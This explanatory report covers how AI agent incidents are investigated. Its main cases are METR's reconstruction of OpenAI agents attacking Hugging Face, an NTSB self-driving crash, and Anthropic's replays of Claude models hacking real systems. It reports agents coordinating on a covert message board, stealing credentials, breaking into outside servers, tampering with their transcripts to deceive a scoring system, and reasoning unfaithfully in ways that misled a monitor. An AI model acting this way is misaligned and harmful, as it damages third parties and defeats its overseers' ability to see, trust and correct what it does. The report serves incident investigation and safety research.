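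Their first main source was a copy OpenAI made on 20 July of the agents' message board. The agents posted messages by creating folders with long names in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. The copy held about 20 million files and folders. Around 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", a convention that put messages at the top of the agents' reverse-alphabetical listings.

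Most of these 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted them separately. METR grouped the fragments by their numbering, joined them and checked whether the result opened as a valid file. This left about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages and some entries that the investigators could not classify, more than 70,000 items in total. The investigators also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the 18.8 million entries without the prefix and found no sign of deliberate communication.

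A later count from the transcripts came to about 110,000 messages. METR thinks this is too high, mainly because the transcripts include messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Logs of attempts and logs of results often differ in this way.

OpenAI selected the transcripts in two batches. It found the first batch, of about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. It found the second, of 1,196, by searching for the board's own address. The batches overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

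The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. METR's investigators looked for places where an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They then assumed that the entries between two such readings were evenly spaced in time. If entry 200 happened at 14:00 and entry 220 at 14:10, they would place entry 210 at 14:05. That estimate would be wrong if a single action took up most of the ten minutes.

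METR tested the method by hiding known times, estimating each one from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the actual time. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test was too easy, as METR acknowledges, because known times tend to occur close together. Estimates were much worse where known times were sparse, and the largest error was about nine hours.

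OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that METR had read from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated times were right to within a few minutes. This suggests that typical errors are small, but it doesn't rule out rare large ones. If one estimate in 20 were hours out, a sample of ten would contain no such error about 60% of the time.

The timeline can therefore order events that were hours apart, but often not events that were minutes apart. For example, one transcript appeared to show an agent tampering with its record before the message board existed. METR believes this was a mistake in the dating, the order of the transcript or the classification.

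### Estimating what was missing

METR used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators drew a random sample of the board's messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the search didn't find that action, the transcript of the agent that wrote the message was missing or incomplete.

The last column of the results table gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated by the exact binomial method. This is the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well.

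| Transcripts searched | Messages sampled | Traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the Hugging Face attack | 3 to their writer | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15, in a more detailed search by OpenAI | 6 to their writer | 16% to 68% |
| About 285 | About 300 about the attack, sampled by OpenAI | 25% to their writer | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 to the exact action | 86% to 97% |
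| About 1,300 | The same 100 | 99 to an agent in the dataset | 95% to almost 100% |

The first sample was tiny, but even 48% would have meant that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI narrowed the range with a larger sample and, after allowing for missed matches, estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then gave METR the wider set.

METR concludes from the final sample that the agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, which is slightly stronger than the sample can support by itself. If other agents had written 5.5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs about one time in 40, so the true figure could be a little under 95%. METR's categories for the sample add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice. If only 98 messages were traced to the agents in the dataset, the 95% confidence interval would run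 from about 93% to 99.8%.

The lower count of messages, those traced to an exact action, matters more for the timeline. Some messages appeared hours after their writer's transcript had ended, so the transcript was probably cut short. Others fell into gaps left by container resets, which returned an agent's computing environment and memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had found messages it had sent but did not remember. METR separately estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. That is consistent with the sample. Overall, METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

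A sample drawn from the board misses anything that was never posted there or had been removed. The agents also used other parts of Artifactory and swapped files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, which METR finds plausible but did not check closely. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. The sample also gives most weight to agents that posted a lot, so it is a poor test of coverage for agents that read the board but posted little.

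### How more data changed the account

METR's investigators visited OpenAI three times, on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, and received the full board late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions. By the end of the second visit, they could describe the main kinds of message but were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They received a larger set of transcripts on the third visit and substantially rewrote the report.

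The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and the investigators first took it for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name. The agent that founded the main board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, which was to attack a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. A later agent with the same task and a bigger budget took a similar name and became one of the main organisers.

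That second agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. In the earlier reading, one of the most important agents in the incident had been mistaken for a project label.

With the wider set, METR could also measure how many agents joined the attack. It found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board did so. The first batch could not have supported such a figure because OpenAI had chosen those transcripts for signs of intrusion, so nearly every agent in them would have looked like an attacker. On the third visit, METR also found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts.

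METR did not confirm why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. They included all 11 that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed the agents, since they had not discussed running out of budget together, but it did not examine the ends of their transcripts.

### Hugging Face's timeline

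Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the victim's side and published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it grouped about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox. A customer of the cloud company Modal was renting this sandbox, and the agents had broken into it and used it as a base. HiddenLayer, a security company, reports that the reconstruction also drew on Hugging Face's own logs. With records from both ends, an investigator can match a command sent from the sandbox to its effect on the victim's servers.

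Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so their number is a poor measure of the damage. Failed attempts belong in a timeline because they show what the agents were looking for, but they also make the successful route harder to identify. Without OpenAI's transcripts, Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from their actions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, gives a somewhat different account of the motive.

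OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same incident for several days without knowing it, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company on 20 July to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI then realised that its agents were responsible for the breach Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. The credentials appeared in both companies' records and linked them more reliably than matching dates could have.

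HiddenLayer worked from a third source, the public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen data. It could study these without either company's internal logs, but they contain only what the agents put there. They are also not fully independent of Hugging Face's other records, because Hugging Face hosts them.

Together the accounts give the following outline, with times in UTC.

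| Time | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to Artifactory, where agents are already leaving messages | One transcript and OpenAI's statements |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erases the earlier messages | OpenAI's statements |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | Board and transcripts |
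| 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face's list of recovered actions begins | Logs from the outside sandbox |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them | Transcripts and board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent uses a malicious dataset to read files on a Hugging Face server | Transcripts and board |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers | Transcripts and board |
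| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once | Transcripts |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face's list of recovered actions ends | Logs from the outside sandbox |

Fortune dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while METR puts it on 11 July. Both dates can be right, because METR found that agents were running code on the outside sandbox by the morning of 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's list probably starts with the sandbox activity. The choice of start date greatly changes any calculation of how long the company took to detect the intrusion.

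### Using AI to read the evidence

Both teams relied heavily on AI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it had analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI agents, which it ran over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline. Elastic, a software company, reports that commercially hosted models had blocked the forensic material, presumably because logs of an attack look much like a request for help with one. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the filters that screen for hacking.

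METR's investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves in their six days on site. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens each. Even at an average of one million, they would have contained about a billion words, which would take one person reading at 250 words a minute more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had $400,000 of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

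Most of the reading was done in "sweeps", in which GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to warn a human. It listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote a summary. METR ran 12 sweeps over the full set, and its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which the investigators did not have time to read closely.

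The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first sweep for deception also missed the altered transcripts, and the sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The estimates also depended on the definitions used. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included other ways of cheating the scoring system.

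Sol's summaries also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents were part of the same intrusion, so a human investigator would not normally accept their approval as an excuse.

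Sol was also one of the models in the attack, so it might protect other agents. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Even without intending to hide anything, a model may fail to report its own habits of reasoning because they seem natural to it.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The break-in and its main stages are well supported because Hugging Face's logs record them independently. The least secure findings are those that something rarely or never happened, such as METR's conclusion that agents only rarely tried to avoid detection by humans. Nobody else has published a check of these findings, and they depend on Sol having recognised the behaviour when it occurred.

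The best check is to test the analysis against known answers, as METR did with its timestamps. Investigators could test sweeps the same way by planting examples of a behaviour in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. The result would show how much weight to give a sweep that finds nothing. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a behaviour occurred, and tests show that the sweep catches it 60% of the time. If the sweep finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 29%.

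A second model from a different developer would also help, especially when the first is implicated. METR used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by project, but Terra is closely related to Sol and may well miss the same things. An investigator could run an open model such as GLM 5.2 on the developer's own machines to keep confidential transcripts on site. Two models can still make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a separate log.

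People also have to read the original entries behind the most important claims. This is slow, since a single message on the board can make no sense without the hours of activity around it. METR's investigators read many messages and some passages themselves, but they acknowledge that they could not read enough of the transcript to confirm Sol's version of some anecdotes in their report.

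## Establishing cause

Many events in the timeline of a failure made no difference to the outcome. Investigators use a counterfactual test to find the ones that did. They suppose that one event or condition had been different and ask whether the accident would still have happened. If a car with a worn tyre hits a pedestrian on a dry road, and the same car with a new tyre would have hit her at the same speed, the worn tyre was not a cause.

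In a serious accident, several conditions usually pass this test, because more than one safeguard had to fail. Investigators who want a single "root cause" have to pick one, and the choice often depends on where they stop asking why. Suppose a driver missed a warning because she was tired from shifts that a manager had set to save money. Investigators could blame the driver, the roster or the budget, depending on how far back they went. ICAO's category of contributing factors lets them report all of these.

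Technical causes explain how a machine or its operator failed. By continuing to ask why, investigators also find organisational causes, which explain why the company had left itself exposed to that failure.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the software classified her.

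| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
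| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None logged | Operator takes the wheel |

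The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its past positions. Whenever it changed the class, it discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the SUV's lane as a new object with no history. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The log recorded no sensor failures, and the sensors had detected her from about 350 feet away, so the fault lay in how the software processed their data.

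By the time the software detected the emergency, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than it was allowed to apply. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

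A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the one-second delay does not by itself explain the death. The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. The software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the SUV would have needed more than a second to reach full braking. If braking had started at once, the SUV would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. With no delay and the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 mph. A test that removes only the delay therefore understates the importance of the braking design.

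The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so 17 out of 20 is not a measured success rate. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Uber had revised that software in response to this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

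The operator could also have prevented the collision. Video shows that about six seconds before impact she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and that she looked up about one second before impact. She was looking there for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been attending to the driving system's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and a television show had been streaming on her account throughout the drive.

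Police returned four nights later with the same SUV to find out what an attentive driver could have seen. One officer stood in dark clothing with a bicycle, and another spotted her from 637 feet away. The second officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look, so the test overstates how far away a driver would have seen the pedestrian. The dashboard video understates it, because the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact and investigators found that people could see much better than the camera. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

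Investigators then looked at why nobody had noticed the operator's inattention. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. The company knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in about ten months to February 2018. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it closely, which is known as automation complacency. Uber had done too little to counter this.

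The Board approved its statement of probable cause by three votes to none, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The changing classifications and the braking delay are in the separate list of findings, not in this statement, and are treated there as limitations and design choices whose risks Uber had to manage.

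Visual Expert, a commentator's website, objects that the probable cause points at the operator and ignores the contributing factors. The Board's statement does include those factors, but ranking them below the operator's distraction is hard to defend. The Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so another operator might well have done the same. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain", Insurance Journal reported. The Board's six recommendations were all addressed to regulators, the state, an association of vehicle administrators or Uber, so the contributing factors turned out to be more useful than the probable cause for preventing another crash.

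### What differs for AI models

Investigators in Tempe could find the rule that discarded an object's history because engineers had written it. An AI model usually has no such rule, and reading its weights does not reveal why it took a particular action. Its outputs also vary between runs, because the software normally chooses each piece of text partly at random. Its chain of thought may include a reason for the action, but that reason could be as unreliable as the Tempe operator's account of the tablet.

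Investigators therefore have to experiment on the model.

| Method | What investigators do | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the same model many times from a chosen point in the transcript | How often the behaviour recurs | The transcript, the same model, and the original environment or a simulation of it |
| Changing one condition | Edit one instruction, tool result or piece of reasoning, then replay | Whether that condition affects the behaviour | As for replay, plus the ability to edit what the model reads, including its own earlier reasoning |
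| Comparing checkpoints | Give the same test to copies saved at different stages of training | When a tendency appeared or faded | Saved checkpoints |
| Tracing to training | Search training records for similar behaviour, or retrain without suspect material | Whether training encouraged it | Training records; for retraining, also the training set-up and a great deal of computing power |

An outside investigator who has the transcript can replay it on a publicly available model, but usually needs the developer's help to edit the model's hidden reasoning. Examining checkpoints and training records requires white-box access.

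Replay cannot fully recreate an incident. If another model simulates the results of the agent's commands, the simulation may contain mistakes that reveal to the agent that it is being tested. A replay that begins halfway through a transcript also includes everything the agent had already done, so the agent may continue a harmful course of action that it would not have started on its own.

Rare behaviour causes a statistical problem. As an illustration, suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 1,200, and that replays are independent of one another. The chance that 100 replays all miss it is

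$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1/1200)} \approx 3{,}600$$

replays. Yet a developer that launched 1,200 such agents would have a 63% chance of at least one harmful action. A hundred clean replays are therefore quite compatible with the failure having happened as the logs describe. They rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. (What to conclude when testers cannot reproduce a fault was also an issue in the dispute over Toyota's software.)

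Investigators can save effort by starting each replay just before the harmful action, because the action is then more likely to recur. This shows how often the model takes the action from that point, but not how often it reaches that point.

### METR's framework

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a framework for investigating agents' propensities, meaning how they tend to behave across situations. Under the proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would track incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

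One group of questions concerns what the agents did and might have done:

- Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active?
- How did their reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they deceive people, or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The other group concerns causes. Investigators would ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, had strengthened the behaviour. They would also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

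To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It also wants them to be able to search training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. For deeper inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe what changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

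Asking whether the agents would have done something worse goes beyond what an accident board usually asks about a crash. The question makes sense for AI because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model in settings quite unlike the one where it failed. The question about fixes is the most practical. Developers who have never measured how often a behaviour occurs cannot tell whether a change to training has reduced it.

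### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic used most of these methods in an alignment assessment it published in September 2026. The assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests where an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). The agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

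- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
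- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into an unrelated system nearby.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task but found that the command did not work, and broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic had reported three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It then thought they were closer to operational failures, with models attacking real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

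The change came largely from experiments. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the results as probable signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought clearly identified about 1% of them that way. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

The company also replayed parts of the three incidents with one thing changed at a time. These are some of the results.

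| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
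| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | Backed away in none of the replays, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Backed away in all of the replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | Acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
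| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of replays, mostly by reading data |

The results for Opus 4.7 are the easiest to interpret. Its chain of thought had already described the target as a real website, so more evidence of that made no difference, but a notice that it lacked permission did. It had wrongly assumed that anything it could reach from the exercise was part of the exercise.

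Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote but not what it did, so its stated belief in a simulation cannot be the whole explanation. Belief still mattered, because an unambiguous statement stopped it. The results are consistent with a model that continues as long as it can doubt that the situation is real. Momentum also seems to have mattered, since three turns of the model's own activity were enough to undo much of the scope reminder's effect.

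The internal research model had looked the most reassuring of the three because it recognised a real company and stopped by itself. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An investigator who ran 20 replays would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stop. In a control, starting the model's reasoning with a neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%, so adding a sentence had some effect in itself, but far too little to explain the jump to 100%.

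In another test, Anthropic told this model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. This suggests a cause in the design of the exercise, as does the broken exit command in the Opus 4.6 incident, and a design problem is much easier to fix than a tendency in the model.

#### How far to trust the model's reasons

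Anthropic cites evaluations of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and others as evidence that models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. Its own follow-up questions add to that evidence. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions could do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time.

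An investigator could also change the model's answer by rewording the question. In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of 234 points where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, one of these tools produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool can invent explanations, and the company treats the result as weak evidence.

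In one test, one of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it had only the instructions, actions and results, but about 1% when it also had the chain of thought. The monitor had apparently accepted the model's claim in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Investigators who use AI to read transcripts should therefore have it assess the actions both with and without the reasoning.

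Despite all this, the company says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Familiarity is a weak reason to trust a method for establishing what caused an action. Replays under different conditions are better evidence of cause because they measure what the model does. They also have faults, including AI graders whose judgements people could not fully check, but a grader that is somewhat too strict or lenient will usually distort the results under both conditions similarly.

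#### Tracing the behaviour to training

Anthropic investigated the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes contained reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The setting really was simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. However, the behaviour became less common during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward it. A small amount of reward in a few flawed tasks could still have kept it from disappearing.

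Anthropic had developed exercises that make a task impossible and reward the model for accepting that it cannot be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them, then released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. The two versions also differed in the penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of the exercises.

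A later experiment came closer to establishing cause. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training, trained a copy from it with a broader set of these exercises, and compared the copy with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce the behaviour, but it does not establish that including the early exercises would have prevented the PyPI attack. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less well behaved.

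In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often they would cause harm in ordinary use.

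The assessment explores organisational causes less fully. It names the configuration error as the immediate cause, describes the decision about which version to release, and admits that the company had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. It says much less about why nobody checked the network connection before the agents ran. Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine and engaged METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

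### Causal questions left open in the Hugging Face case

METR inferred a plausible motive from the agents' transcripts. Many of the agents on the message board had an impossible task, because nobody could exploit the software flaw they were supposed to use. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. But they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. Before METR's investigation, The Decoder had reported that the aim was to steal solutions.

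As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the flags would have been accepted. If so, an agent that knew how the scoring worked would have had no reason to attack. An investigator would want to test that counterfactual before relying on it, because it rests largely on the reasons the agents wrote down. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents rested on the same kind of evidence.

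The obvious tests would be to replay the agents with solvable tasks, with accurate information about scoring, without the message board, or with a way to report a broken task. METR's investigators could not run these tests on the unreleased research model behind nearly all of the attacking agents, because they could not query it. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it ran only a small share of the attacking agents, and Anthropic's replays show how differently two models can act from the same point in a transcript.

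In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack, none of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack, or get high scores by cheating, attacked it in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model was also run about 50 times, any one of them could still have an attack rate of up to about 6%. The experiment makes it more plausible that rewarding cheating during training contributed to the real attack, but it used another company's models and deliberately easy exploits.

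Checking that explanation would require OpenAI's training records. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned remedies, so METR could not establish whether training had rewarded the model for getting round obstacles, whether the earlier incidents had the same cause, or whether the remedies would remove that cause. OpenAI could investigate all three questions if it has kept the relevant checkpoints and training records.

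## Investigations that depend on the developer's consent

Outside investigators without legal powers can work inside an AI developer only if it invites them. They first negotiate access terms with the developer, which set what they may see, ask and publish. The developer can refuse any request, and the investigators cannot make it hand anything over. They can turn down the invitation or tell the public what the developer refused.

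Several of the gaps in what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack result from the terms that METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI.

### Questions and dates

METR published its view of what a full investigation should cover on 28 July 2026. It reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day, and the investigators went on site that evening. The agreement allowed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, for testing only or never meant for release?
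2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions in METR's framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three subjects from the framework are missing: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

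The choice of questions limited the causes the investigators could find. In response to the seventh question, METR said that the benchmark's impossible tasks were one of the causes. The ExploitGym paper estimates that agents cannot exploit 30% to 40% of its target programs in the intended way. The investigators could not examine the agents' training in the same way. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but METR could not follow this up. A reader of the seven answers might conclude that the test was more to blame than the training, even though the investigators were free to examine only the test.

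OpenAI also chose the start date, 26 June, and the end date, 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package store that held the message board, on the start date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date. METR's transcripts support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

The window covers the attack on Hugging Face much better than it covers the whole failure. OpenAI said in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to The Indian Express, the agents got into an OpenAI computer cluster and obtained keys and credentials that exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. OpenAI's 38-page technical report covers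 the full two months, but in less depth than METR's 91-page report. METR's report provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of events after 13 July.

The cut-off also made the evidence from inside the window less reliable. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory, which probably made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR had no transcripts from those last days, so it could not check whether any agent had changed the messages. It thinks this is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it. Even when investigators are examining only a single week, they should be able to trace their evidence up to the time it was copied.

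### Data, staff and time

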